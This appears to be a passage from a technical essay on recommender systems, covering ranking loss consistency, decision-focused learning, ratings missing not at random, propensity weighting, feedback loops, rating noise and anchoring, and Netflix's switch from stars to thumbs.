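The order *Alien*, *Brazil*, *Casablanca* contradicts seven comparisons, and every other order contradicts more. But minimising the logarithmic pair loss gives scores of about 0.50 for *Alien*, 0 for *Casablanca* and −0.37 for *Brazil*, an order that contradicts eight. *Casablanca*'s seven wins over *Alien* keep its score close to *Alien*'s, while *Brazil* lost every comparison with *Alien*, and its single win over *Casablanca* is not enough to put it ahead. A million comparisons in the same proportions would give the same scores.

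These preferences aren't especially contradictory. *Alien* has a net lead of two over *Brazil*, *Brazil* has a net lead of one over *Casablanca*, and *Alien* has a net lead of three over *Casablanca*, which equals the sum of the other two. Duchi and colleagues call data low-noise when, whenever one item leads a second and the second leads a third, the first leads the third by at least the sum of those two leads. They prove that even on low-noise data, no convex loss of the usual pairwise form is consistent, and that variants requiring a wider margin for stronger preferences are also inconsistent.

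Their own loss is linear in the difference between two scores, with a penalty to stop the scores from growing without limit. With a squared penalty, each film's score is proportional to its net wins. In the example, the net wins are 5 for *Alien*, −1 for *Brazil* and −4 for *Casablanca*, so the scores put the films in the right order. They prove that this loss is consistent for low-noise data.

They also tested the new loss on 100,000 MovieLens ratings. With 160,000 training pairs, its average weighted pair loss on test data was 0.461, against 0.474 for both the hinge and the logarithmic loss. The new loss had the lowest average at every training set size. But the improvement is less than 3%, so an inconsistent surrogate did only slightly worse here. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013) later proposed combining many people's preferences before training on them.

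Switching to a different convex loss cannot solve the problem in general. *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking* (Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari, 2012) proves that no convex surrogate is calibrated for pairwise disagreement, the unweighted count of contradicted preferences. The same is true of average precision and expected reciprocal rank, two measures from search engine research.

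Expected reciprocal rank shows why. Suppose a viewer works down a list and has a one-half chance of stopping at each relevant film she reaches. The measure is the expected value of 1 divided by the position where she stops, or 0 if she never does. Suppose also that a comedy fan uses the account 60% of the time and a horror fan 40%, and that the catalogue has two comedies and one horror film. The best list puts the horror film between the comedies and scores 0.450. Putting both comedies first scores 0.442, and putting the horror film first scores 0.400.

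There are two best lists, since either comedy can go first. A calibrated surrogate must give nearly minimal loss to some set of scores for each list. If the surrogate is convex, every set of scores on the straight line between those two also has nearly minimal loss. Somewhere on that line the two comedies have equal scores, so the horror film's score cannot fall strictly between them. The program would then sometimes produce a worse list at nearly minimal loss, so the surrogate is not calibrated.

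Calauzènes and Usunier later proved that if any convex surrogate is consistent with a ranking measure, squared error with a suitable label is too. Where squared error can't be consistent, they showed that any consistent surrogate must have bad local minima for some data. So with unlimited data, a more elaborate convex loss can't solve any ranking task that regression can't. The case for using one has to be that it learns faster from limited data.

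Proofs of inconsistency don't show how much a mismatch worsens results in practice. Wegmeth, Vente and Purucker (2024), in *Revealing the Hidden Impact of Top-N Metrics on Optimization in Recommender Systems*, trained recommenders on their usual losses and then tried every way of picking five positions from the top ten on 20 datasets. The best alternative to taking the first five changed NDCG by less than 0.4% on records of behaviour and less than 1.5% on ratings. This suggests that the order near the top was about right on average, although picking the same positions for everybody can't reveal mistakes in individual lists.

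### Training on the cost of the decision

Many programs predict the value of several options and then choose the best. In decision-focused learning, engineers train the predictor on the result of that choice. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2022), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, define a loss, the SPO loss, that equals the regret of the decision. Suppose that film C is worth 4.0 stars to a viewer and film D is worth 3.5:

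| Predicted value of C | Predicted value of D | Total squared error | Film chosen | SPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 3.7 | 0.20 | D | 0.5 |
| 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.00 | C | 0 |

The predictions in the second row have ten times the squared error but lead to the right choice. However, the SPO loss is flat except for a jump where the two predictions are equal, so Elmachtoub and Grigas train on a convex surrogate called SPO+. With two options it reduces to

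$$\max\left(0,\; d - 2\hat{d}\right)$$

where *d* is the better option's true lead and *d̂* is its predicted lead. Here *d* is 0.5. The first row has a predicted lead of −0.1 and a loss of 0.7, and the second has a predicted lead of 2.5 and a loss of zero. This is a hinge loss that grows with the stakes, so confusing two films of nearly equal value costs little.

The consistency proof for SPO+ requires, among other conditions, that the true values vary symmetrically around their averages. Without that symmetry, minimizing SPO+ loss can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose film A's chance of five stars rises to 55%. Its average is then 3.2, still below film B's 3.4, but A is the better film more than half the time. Expected SPO+ loss is lowest when the program predicts that A leads by 0.8 stars, so the program chooses A and gives up 0.2 stars on average. Minimizing squared error would have led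 it to choose B.

Why not always use squared error, then? The argument for the conditional mean assumed that the model could predict any value for any case, and real models can't. Suppose that a program chooses between a long film and a short one, and knows only how many hours the viewer has free. The long film's true lead is −0.4 stars with one hour free, −0.4 with two hours and 4.0 with three. The model must predict the lead with a straight line:

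| Hours free | True lead of the long film | Line with the lowest squared error | Line with zero SPO+ loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | −1.13 | −2.4 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 1.07 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 3.27 | 2.0 |

The line with the lowest squared error wrongly recommends the long film to viewers with two hours free. The other line has more than twice the total squared error but leads to the right choice every time. When the model is too simple to be right everywhere, the loss determines where it will be wrong, and SPO+ favours errors that don't change the decision.

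### Limits of the proofs

Bartlett and colleagues assume unlimited data and allow every possible function as a model, and the ranking proofs make similar assumptions. Newer work on *H*-consistency bounds drops the assumption about models and considers only the set *H* that the engineer allows, such as straight lines. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) presents such bounds for linear functions and neural networks with one hidden layer. They limit how far a model falls short of the best model in *H* on the intended loss, given how far it falls short on the surrogate. But without an extra term, such a bound can't hold for squared error in the example of the long film, because the straight line with the lowest squared error makes worse choices than another straight line. The strongest results so far also concern classification more than ranking.

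Limited data is a bigger problem in a large catalogue. Suppose that a model's predictions differ from the true average ratings by a root mean square of ε over *n* films. If the model picks the wrong film, the regret is at most the sum of its errors on the chosen film and the best one. That sum is largest when those two films have all the error, in equal amounts, which gives

$$\text{regret} \le \varepsilon\sqrt{2n}$$

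Guaranteeing a regret of at most half a star requires ε to be at most 0.035 with 100 films and 0.003 with the 17,770 films of the Netflix Prize. These limits assume the worst case, whereas a real model's errors are spread over many films. Still, a guarantee that holds in the limit can be almost useless at the accuracy engineers reach in practice.

All these proofs also take the label as given. Minimizing squared error on predicted plays leads to the list with the most expected plays, whether or not viewers are glad they watched.

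## Why can a model that predicts past ratings well choose badly?

The guarantees in the previous section assume that engineers can average the loss over the cases their model will later be used on. With ratings, they usually can't. People mostly watch films they expect to like and rate only some of what they watch, so a service collects far more ratings from a film's fans than from people who would have hated it. Statisticians call the absent ratings missing not at random, because the chance that a rating is recorded depends on the rating itself. If the only missing ratings were every tenth one, lost to a server fault, the rest would still be a fair sample.

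Suppose a viewer would give 5 stars to 10 films in a catalogue of 100 and 2 stars to the other 90. She has an 80% chance of watching and rating each of the 10, and a 10% chance for each of the 90. On average, her records hold 8 ratings of 5 stars and 9 of 2 stars. Their mean is 58/17, or about 3.4, while the mean over the whole catalogue is 2.3. Holding back some of her ratings for a test won't expose the difference, because the held-back ratings come from the same records.

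Selection can change how a model ranks films because it affects some films much more than others. Predicting 1.1 stars too many for every film would leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose one viewer in ten would give a horror film 5 stars and everyone else would give it 1, but only its fans ever watch it. Everyone watches a drama and gives it 4. A model trained on these ratings predicts that a new viewer will give the horror film 5 stars and the drama 4. Its RMSE on held-out ratings is zero, yet it recommends the horror film to every newcomer. The one newcomer in ten who loves the horror film has no regret, but the other nine would have rated the drama 3 stars higher, so the average regret is 2.7 stars.

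### Songs that listeners picked and songs drawn at random

To measure selection, researchers need ratings of things that people did not choose. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2007), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, collected such ratings from users of LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service. Each participant rated ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000 and could play a 30-second clip of each. The researchers compared these ratings with those the same people had entered during normal use, focusing on 5,400 participants who had already rated at least ten songs.

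Ratings of four and five stars were many times rarer for the random songs. In about 1,700 cases a participant had rated the same song both ways, and the two ratings agreed well, so the survey itself had not made people harsher. Marlin and colleagues also used 400 of the participants to estimate how likely a rating of each value was to enter LaunchCast's records:

| Stars the listener would give | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
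|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rating enters the records | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.027 | 0.063 | 0.225 |

A five-star rating was about 16 times as likely to appear as a one-star rating. Yet 78% of participants said they rate songs they hate "very often", compared with 94% for songs they love and 37% for songs they feel neutral about. One-star ratings were probably still much rarer because listeners could shape their LaunchCast stations through their ratings, so they seldom heard songs they hated. If so, both the listeners and the system influenced which songs were rated.

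Next, Marlin and colleagues took a standard model that sorts listeners into groups with similar tastes and trained it on about 218,000 ratings from normal use. On 50,000 ratings of randomly chosen songs, its predictions were off by 1.21 stars on average. Versions with more groups fitted the training ratings better but did slightly worse on the random songs. When they added the chances in the table to the model, the average error fell to 0.71 stars.

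That is a large gain from asking 400 people to rate ten random songs each. The random ratings were essential. A version that had to learn the chances during training beat the standard model but did not come close to 0.71, even with a strong push towards the right values.

### Treating a missing rating as weak evidence

If people tend not to rate what they dislike, the absence of a rating is itself a small sign of dislike. Steck (2010), in *Training and Testing of Recommender Systems on Data Missing not at Random*, used this to train recommenders. Steck and Xin (2010), in *A Generalized Probabilistic Framework and its Variants for Training Top-k Recommender Systems*, describe a similar method that adds an invented rating of 2 stars for every pair of user and film. Apart from the usual penalty on large parameters, training minimises

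$$\sum_{\text{recorded}} (r - \hat{r})^2 + w \sum_{\text{all pairs}} (2 - \hat{r})^2$$

where *r* is the recorded rating, *r̂* the predicted one and *w* a small weight. In their tests on the Netflix Prize data the largest *w* was 0.005. That sounds negligible, but the data have about 85 pairs of user and film for each actual rating, so together the invented ratings get about 40% as much weight as the real ones. The prediction for an unrated film drifts towards 2 unless the ratings of similar users pull it up.

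Steck reported large improvements in hit rate over sophisticated methods that minimise RMSE on recorded ratings. His patent application, *Recommender System with Training Function Based on Non-Random Missing Data* (2012), puts the gain over methods that ignore missing ratings at 40–50% on an unnamed public dataset.

These hit rates also come from incomplete records, but Steck argues that they can be trusted more than RMSE because recall needs only the mild assumption that users' favourites go missing at random and lower ratings go missing more often, in any pattern. The viewer with 100 films fits this assumption. Each of her ten favourites has the same chance of appearing, so the eight or so that do appear are a random sample. The share of those eight near the top of a list is a fair estimate of the share for all ten.

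*Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results* (2020) argues that the assumption is unlikely to hold in practice, because people also choose films for reasons other than liking them. A heavily advertised film, for example, may get ratings from most of the people who would love it, and an obscure one from hardly any. Steck and Xin had tested how much this matters. If a favourite's chance of being recorded rises in proportion to the film's true popularity, each recorded favourite should be weighted in inverse proportion to the square root of the film's number of five-star ratings. One five-star rating for a film with 100 of them then counts as much as ten for a film with 10,000.

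The results depend heavily on how ratings are assumed to go missing. If favourites go missing at random, a bestseller list does surprisingly well and an ordinary matrix factorisation model with an RMSE of 0.922 has low recall, much as Cremonesi and colleagues found. If popular favourites are far more likely to appear in the data, the bestseller list does poorly. Nobody knows which is true of the Netflix data, so the popularity list's success in earlier tests may be partly due to the way ratings go missing. Steck and Xin found that a suitably small weight on the invented ratings improved recall in every scenario they tried.

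### Weighting each rating by its chance of appearing

If an engineer knows how likely each rating was to appear, she can correct for the missing ratings by weighting the records. In the example of the 100 films, the viewer rates 80% of the 5-star films and 10% of the 2-star films, so each 5-star record stands for 1/0.8 = 1.25 films and each 2-star record stands for 1/0.1 = 10 films. The weighted total is 8 × 1.25 × 5 + 9 × 10 × 2 = 230 stars, and dividing by 100 films gives the true mean of 2.3.

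Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, apply the same correction to any measure that adds up over pairs of user and film, including squared error and DCG:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{recorded}} \frac{\text{loss}_i}{p_i}$$

Here *n* is the number of pairs, recorded or not, and *p*ᵢ is the chance that pair *i* is recorded, called its propensity. This method, inverse-propensity weighting, gives the right answer on average because pair *i* adds lossᵢ/*p*ᵢ with probability *p*ᵢ and nothing otherwise, for an average of lossᵢ.

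To check the formula, they needed a dataset with no missing ratings, so they filled the gaps in a MovieLens dataset with a model's predictions and adjusted these to a realistic spread of ratings. They then revealed about 5% of the ratings, with low ratings much less likely to be included, and scored several deliberately flawed predictors. One predicted 5 stars for some films rated 1 in the completed dataset, and another did the same for an equal number of films rated 4.

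| Predictor | True average miss | Plain average over records | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes 1-star films for 5-star films | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Mistakes 4-star films for 5-star films | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The first predictor is about four times worse, and its mistakes would put terrible films at the top of people's lists. But the plain average makes it look about 16 times better, because the records include hardly any of the one-star ratings.

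Engineers can also train on the weighted loss. Schnabel and colleagues did this with matrix factorisation and tested it on ratings of randomly chosen items. On Yahoo's song ratings, the mean squared error fell from 1.89 to 0.99. They also asked 290 online workers to find the coat they most wanted among 300 in a mock shop, then rate 24 coats they had looked at and 16 chosen at random. In that experiment, the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09.

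These results are encouraging, but the improvements are in rating error. Some of the gain may come from uniformly lower predictions, which would leave everyone's list of recommendations unchanged. The Yahoo test also gave the weighted method an advantage, because the researchers used 5% of the random ratings to estimate the propensities.

### When the chances are small or unknown

The formula is right on average, but a single estimate can be far off. Suppose the viewer's chance of rating each 2-star film were 0.01 instead of 0.1. In about 40% of cases, her records would contain none of the 90 films, and the estimated mean for the catalogue would be around 0.5 stars. Each 2-star film in her records would raise the estimate by 2 stars, because it would count as 100 films. The standard deviation of the estimate would be 1.9 stars, compared with 0.6 in the original example.

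Averaging over many viewers reduces this noise. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of films also often makes the estimated mean more stable. It keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded ratings but adds a small bias. If a film has no chance of appearing, however, no weight can correct for its absence.

The engineer may have the chances wrong. If the engineer believes the chance that the viewer rates a 2-star film is 0.2 when it is really 0.1, the expected estimate is 1.4 instead of 2.3, which is almost as far off as the uncorrected 3.4. Dividing by the sum of the weights would give about 2.5, which is much closer.

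Engineers can record the chances if a program decides at random what to show, but they have to estimate them if users choose for themselves. They can collect a small random sample, as with the Yahoo songs, or predict who rates what from known facts such as age or whether the shop was promoting a coat. The second method fails if people's choices depend on things that nobody recorded, such as a friend's recommendation.

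In Schnabel and colleagues' simulations, weighting with poor propensity estimates still beat no weighting. However, *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, calls checking estimated propensities an open problem for this kind of selection. It also notes that most methods correct for only one or two biases, although several usually occur together. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) addresses this second problem with the same weighted loss.

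### A bound on regret

How much can a viewer lose if a model does well on the records? Let *b* be the best film for her and *c* the film with the highest predicted value, which the program shows. With *v* for true values and *v̂* for predicted ones, the regret is

$$v_b - v_c = (v_b - \hat{v}_b) + (\hat{v}_b - \hat{v}_c) + (\hat{v}_c - v_c)$$

The middle term is never positive, because the program chose *c* because it had the highest prediction. The regret is therefore at most the size of the error on *b* plus the size of the error on *c*.

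The test score limits both errors, but only to the extent that the records contain those films. If film *i* makes up a share *q*ᵢ of the records, its squared error times *q*ᵢ can't exceed the mean squared error, or MSE. The error itself is then at most √(MSE/*q*ᵢ). Let *C* be the larger of 1/*q* for the two films. Then

$$\text{regret} \le 2\sqrt{C \times \text{MSE}}$$

The bound also covers many viewers and systems that vary their choices. *C* is then the largest ratio between how often either the new system or the best possible one shows a film to a viewer and how often that pair appears in the data. The mean squared error on the recommendations is at most *C* times the mean squared error on the records, and the average absolute error is at most the square root of the mean squared error.

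Model X, which was exactly right about 99 films and predicted 5 stars for the worst one, had an MSE of 0.16. If the data contain all 100 films equally often, *C* is 100 and the bound on regret is 8 stars. The true regret was 3.5 stars. The bound in the previous section, which assumed equal coverage, is tighter at 5.7 stars, but neither bound is useful on a five-star scale.

The new bound is more informative when coverage is unequal. Suppose the worst film accounts for only one record in 1,000, because people avoid it. Model X's MSE on the records falls to 0.016 and its RMSE from 0.4 to 0.13, so it looks three times as accurate, but it still recommends the same terrible film. *C* rises to 1,000, which offsets the lower error and keeps the bound at 8 stars. If nobody has rated the film, the RMSE is zero and *C* is infinite.

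The bound is reassuring only if the RMSE and *C* are both small. With an RMSE of 0.1 and a *C* of 4, the regret is at most 0.4 stars. With the Netflix Prize winner's RMSE of 0.8567, the regret could be as high as 1.7 stars even if *C* were 1, although part of that RMSE comes from unpredictable viewers rather than mistakes about films.

Errors on the two films also have different consequences after launch. If the program overrates a film, it shows the film, viewers rate it badly, and the next round of training can correct the mistake. If the program underrates the best film, it never shows that film, so it collects no ratings that could correct the mistake.

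### When offline gains met A/B tests

Offline evaluation means scoring a model on records of past behaviour without showing its choices to anyone. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe how Netflix did this in 2015. Engineers might train 100 variants of a ranking algorithm on data that stopped two days earlier, then have each variant rank the catalogue for a sample of members. They then checked how high each variant ranked the videos those members had played in the last two days. This is fast, but it assumes that members would have played the same videos whatever Netflix had recommended.

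That assumption favours algorithms that resemble the current one. At the time, members used the homepage to find two of every three hours of video they streamed. If a new algorithm recommends a wonderful film that the homepage never showed, few members will have played it, and the recommendation counts as a miss. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt suggest taking into account how much a new algorithm differs from the current one when interpreting offline results, but they knew of no good way to measure that difference.

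Netflix therefore used offline results to decide which algorithms to A/B test. An A/B test randomly assigns users to versions of a system and compares their behavior. Netflix typically compared five to ten variants over two to six months, measuring total viewing, cancellations and use of the part of the service that had changed. When about half of members stay, detecting a difference of 0.1 percentage points in that share takes about two million members per variant, so no company can run such a test for every setting of every model.

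Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote that offline experiments did not predict A/B test results as well as they would like. Intuition predicted them no better. In their example, two lists show titles similar to the series *House of Cards*. The list that looks more relevant, which includes the original British version, lost to one with a stronger bias towards popular titles.

*Deep learning for recommender systems* (Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues, 2021) reports that the problem became acute when Netflix adopted deep learning. Some new models had large offline gains that disappeared in A/B tests, and in rare cases members did worse with the new model. The paper doesn't give the number of tests or the size of the losses, so we can't tell from it how often such reversals happen.

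They offer two main explanations. The first is that the model may be trained for the wrong goal, and a stronger model can solve the wrong problem more accurately. The second is that deployment differs from the training data. For example, giving a model the exact time of each play, instead of categories such as the day of the week, improved an offline ranking measure by more than 30 percentage points. But a deployed model always makes predictions for times later than its training data, and nobody knows how far ahead it can safely extrapolate, so Netflix retrains such models regularly.

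Weighting the training data is the standard way to correct for this kind of difference. Steck and colleagues point to evidence that weighting works less well with powerful deep-learning models. A plausible reason is that a model flexible enough to fit every recorded rating exactly has no training errors left to weight.

### Training on responses to the system's own choices

After launch, a recommender also influences its own future training data. Suppose two films are equally good, and a program always shows the one with more plays. Film A starts with 10 plays and film B with 9. If the program shows one film each evening and viewers play it half the time, after 100 evenings A has about 60 plays and B still has 9. A model that ranks A far above B would now do very well when tested on these past plays, although the films are equally good and began only one play apart.

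Gomez-Uribe and Hunt acknowledge a "strong positive feedback loop" of this kind at Netflix, and say that most of its models did not account for it. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt studied such loops by simulation in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2018). *T-RECS* (2021), which presents a tool for such simulations, describes the set-up. At each step, a model shows every simulated user the items it predicts will suit that user best. The user knows only imperfectly how good each item would be, pays more attention to some positions in the list than others, and picks one item. To isolate the effect of the loop, the experimenter compares models trained once with models retrained repeatedly on users' choices from their lists.

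In a simulation, Chaney and colleagues found that the feedback loop made users' behaviour more alike without a matching gain in how much they benefited. People with similar tastes should get similar recommendations, but the simulated users became more alike than they would have if everyone had received the items that suited them best. The size of the effect depends on the rules the researchers gave the simulated users, so the study doesn't show how strong such loops are on a real service.

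### Randomised exploration and off-policy evaluation

The most direct remedy is to show some items at random. Suppose a program picks a film at random from the catalogue of 100 on one evening in ten, and otherwise shows the film with the highest predicted rating. Every film then has at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of appearing each evening, so the program will occasionally show a film whose rating it has predicted too low. With a million such viewers, each film gets about 1,000 random showings a night.

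Suppose a viewer would give ten of the films 5 stars and the rest 2, and the film the program ranks highest is one of the ten. A random film would then get 2.7 stars less on average, so showing one every ten evenings lowers her average rating by 0.27 stars. Showing one every hundred evenings would reduce the drop to 0.027 stars, but would also produce a tenth as many random showings.

Contextual bandits are algorithms that choose when to take such risks, using what they know about the user and the situation. Netflix recorded the probability with which they made each recommendation, so its engineers didn't have to estimate these propensities. Steck and colleagues found the approach very effective in online tests. With careful design, the initial harm to members was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

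Recorded probabilities also allow off-policy evaluation, which uses data from an old system to estimate how a new one would have performed. Suppose that on each of 1,000 evenings the old system showed film A with probability 0.9 and film B with probability 0.1. Viewers liked A on 450 of its 900 evenings and B on 60 of its 100, so the old system's success rate was 51%. To estimate the success rate of a new system that always shows B, an engineer ignores the evenings with A and counts each evening with B ten times, because B had a one-in-ten chance of being shown. This gives 600 successes out of 1,000, or 60%.

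The method has the same weakness as other inverse-propensity estimates. If the old system had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing B, a single success would raise the estimate by 100 percentage points. *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results* adds that such methods are difficult to apply to the datasets researchers commonly use. Star-rating datasets don't usually include what the site showed each person or with what probability.

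Netflix also weakens the loop without randomness by training on what members play after a search. In 2015 about 20% of the hours members streamed came from searches. If the homepage fails to recommend a film a member wants, she may search for it, and her play then corrects the mistake in the next round of training. Steck and colleagues call this an effective component because it has no downside for members, but say it is hard to tell how far it breaks the loop. Search also can't help with a film the member has never heard of.

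## Does a star rating measure satisfaction?

Weighting and random exploration can give engineers a fair sample of ratings, but they don't show whether a rating measures how much the viewer enjoyed the film. A measurement must be reliable, meaning that repeating it gives the same result, and valid, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. It can be reliable without being valid. If a viewer gives every film four stars, her ratings are perfectly reliable but contain no information about which films she liked.

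### Rating the same film twice

In 2009 Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver asked people to rate the same films more than once. The RMSE between one person's ratings ranged from 0.557 to 0.816 stars. The program that won the Netflix Prize had an RMSE of 0.8567, so at the upper end of that range, a person's earlier rating predicted their next one only slightly better than the program predicted a Netflix user's rating.

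This inconsistency sets a floor under the RMSE of any model. Say that each rating is the viewer's settled opinion plus a random error, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ. A program that knew every settled opinion exactly would still have an RMSE of σ. Two ratings of the same film contain two separate errors, so the RMSE between them, *D*, is larger than σ:

$$D^2 = 2\sigma^2 \qquad \text{lowest possible RMSE} = \sigma = \frac{D}{\sqrt{2}}$$

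According to the 2009 figures, the floor on prediction error, which researchers call the magic barrier, is between 0.39 and 0.58 stars. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* defines the barrier as the expected squared error of the best possible algorithm and describes a study to estimate it among users of a commercial film site.

If Netflix's customers were about as inconsistent as these participants, between a fifth and nearly half of the winner's mean squared error was noise that no program could have predicted. Without that noise, the winner's 10% improvement on Cinematch would be 12% to 16%, measured as improvement in predicting settled opinions. A model whose RMSE falls below the floor has matched the accidents in one particular set of ratings rather than learned more about taste, and it would lose that advantage if the same people rated the films again.

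Noise in ratings can also change which of two models looks better. In the experiment reported in *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017), people rated the same film trailers several times. Only 35% gave the same rating every time, about half gave two different ratings, and 15% gave three or more. The paper argues that one system can beat another on the first round of ratings and lose to it on the next.

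How much this noise matters depends on the size of the test set and of the gap between the entries being compared. The Netflix Prize test set had about 1.4 million ratings, so most of the noise averaged out. For two entries whose predictions typically differ by a tenth of a star, the higher estimate of the noise implies that the difference between their RMSEs would typically have changed by about 0.00006 if every customer had rated the films again. That is tiny compared with the winner's lead of almost 0.1 over Cinematch, but not compared with the 0.0001 that separated the top two teams on the public leaderboard.

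The noise matters much more for a single viewer. If σ is 0.5 and she likes one film half a star more than another, she has roughly a one-in-four chance of rating them in the wrong order. Asking her to rate each film again would help, since averaging two ratings cuts the noise by about 30%, but it doubles the number of ratings she has to give. In *Rate it again*, Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009) used repeated ratings in a similar way to clean the data before training.

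### Ratings that lean towards the prediction

Random errors cancel out over many ratings, but errors that all point the same way do not. A recommender can cause this second kind of error by showing its prediction to people who are about to rate a film, because of anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to drift towards a number they have just seen.

Cosley, Lam and colleagues, in *Is seeing believing?* (2003), studied two features of the rating page, the scale and the displayed prediction. They found that the scale made little difference, but people tended to rate towards the displayed prediction, whether or not it was accurate. Users could also detect a system that manipulated its predictions, so a service probably couldn't shift ratings at will without being noticed.

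Anchoring gives the model whose predictions are displayed an unfair advantage in tests. Suppose a viewer's settled opinion of a film is 3 stars, but the current model shows her a prediction of 4, which pulls her rating a quarter of the way towards it, to 3.25 (the quarter is an invented figure). A rival model, whose prediction she never saw, predicted 2.2. The rival is closer to her settled opinion, with an error of 0.8 stars against the current model's 1, but a test that uses her recorded rating favours the current model, by 0.75 to 1.05.

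| Model | Prediction | Distance from her opinion | Distance from her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current, displayed | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Rival, not displayed | 2.2 | 0.8 | 1.05 |

The rival's prediction is closer to her opinion of the film, but it does worse on the test. In this example, the distortion would fade if engineers kept retraining the model on new ratings alone, because the displayed prediction would fall to 3.25 and the next rating to about 3.06. But the model would make new mistakes on new films and new viewers, and each would look smaller in the ratings than it was. Engineers could measure the effect by hiding the prediction from a random group of users until they had rated the film.

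### A good film, a good evening, or a film for tonight

Suppose that viewers were perfectly consistent and saw no predictions. Their stars could still answer any of three questions: how good the film is, how much they enjoyed the evening, or how much they would like to watch it tonight. A viewer who comes home tired might answer like this:

| Question | War documentary | Silly comedy |
|---|---|---|
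| How good is the film? | 5 | 3 |
| How good was the evening you spent watching it? | 4 | 4 |
| How much do you want to watch it tonight? | 2 | 5 |

A recommender trained on the first answer puts the documentary at the top of her homepage, where she passes over it every night. One trained on the last answer shows her the comedy. The middle row, where the two films tie, is closest to her satisfaction.

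A page with five stars doesn't specify what question the rater should answer, and people may interpret it differently. A model trained on all the ratings together then learns a mixture of answers to different questions.

### Films that customers rent and don't watch

The gap between the first and last rows also appears in people's behavior. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, studied it using records from Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. Customers kept an ordered list of films they wanted, had up to three at home at once, and paid no late fees. They therefore chose twice, first when they added a film to their list to watch later, and again when they picked one of the discs at home to watch that evening.

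The researchers distinguished "should" films, which mainly offer long-term benefits, from "want" films, which mainly offer immediate pleasure. They had 145 volunteers score films on both counts, subtracted the want score from the should score, and used features such as genre and age to estimate scores for all 17,258 films in Quickflix's database. Documentaries scored high and horror films low.

The main test used pairs of films that a customer had rented one after the other, with the one she had ranked higher arriving first. Returning the second film before the first counted as a reversal.

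| First film rented | Pairs | Share returned in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| The more "should" of the two | 6,019 | 13.3% |
| The more "want" of the two | 5,945 | 11.3% |

After adjustment for film length and differences between customers, the gap was 1.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7. That estimate is rather uncertain on its own, but other results are consistent with it. Across 101,545 rentals, customers kept films longer the higher the films were on the should scale. The model predicts that the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary at the top of the scale, about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*, at the bottom.

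Milkman and colleagues attribute this to present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards. They considered two other explanations. One was that customers keep documentaries longer because they like them more, perhaps to watch them again. But the should films were rented less often than the others, and adjusting for popularity hardly changed the result. The other was that customers sensibly keep a serious film until they are in the mood for it. But the delay shrank as customers gained experience, which the researchers would not expect if it had been sensible all along. They also surveyed 121 people who had returned films out of order in this way. 64.5% answered that the want film was more appealing at the time, and 31.4% that they were saving the should film for the right mood.

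The second explanation is more plausible than they suggest, since almost a third of the people they asked chose it. The records also show when customers returned the discs, not when they watched them. The effect is small, too. Customers returned close to nine in ten pairs in the order they had rented them, whichever kind of film came first, although in some of those pairs the second disc must have arrived too late to be returned first.

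In the study, a film's average subscriber rating did not significantly help predict how long customers kept it, once its genre, age and other features were taken into account. Customers were no more likely to return a highly rated film quickly than a poorly rated one of the same kind.

### From stars to thumbs

Netflix noticed a similar mismatch. The company said it once had more than 10 billion star ratings and that more than half its members had rated over 50 titles. Members would give documentaries five stars and silly films three but watch the silly films more often, Variety reported from a press briefing in March 2017. Todd Yellin, the company's vice-president of product, told reporters that "the implicit signal of your behavior is more important". The following month, Netflix replaced the stars with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, according to Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches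 Its Star Ratings* (2017).

Yellin's example shows that stars are a poor forecast of what people will watch, but they may still be a good record of what people thought. The viewer in the table above could give the documentary five stars and play the comedy three times as often without any inconsistency, because the rating measures opinion and the play count measures viewing.

Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* gave a reason that has more to do with validity, which was that many members were confused about what the stars did. On shopping and restaurant sites, users rate as reviewers, and their ratings go into a public average. Netflix used a member's ratings to personalise her own suggestions. A member who thought she was reviewing would naturally judge the film's quality rather than whether she wanted more like it. Netflix argued that when people use thumbs, they understand that they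 are teaching the system their tastes.

In 2016, Netflix tested thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on hundreds of thousands of members, who entered three times as many ratings as with stars. This increase measures how often people rate, not how accurately. Netflix's announcement gives no figures on whether the new ratings led to better recommendations or happier members.

A thumbs rating also holds less information than a star rating. Suppose 90% of viewers mildly like film E and give it 3.5 stars, while 70% love film F and give it 5. The remaining viewers of each film give it 2 stars. If viewers give a thumbs-up to whatever they like, E gets 90% approval and F gets 70%, even though F averages 4.1 stars and E about 3.4. Collecting three times as many thumbs ratings would cut the random error in the approval rates by a factor of about 1.7, but it still wouldn't show which viewers loved a film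 and which only mildly liked it.

Replacing stars with a thumbs up or down doesn't remove the noise either. A viewer who wavers between four stars and five gives a thumbs up either way, but one who can't decide whether she liked a film may give opposite answers on different occasions.

Netflix defined a thumbs-down as not being interested in watching a title, and stopped suggesting that title on the homepage. So someone who had seen a film and hated it gave the same answer as someone who never intended to see it.

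### What Netflix collects now

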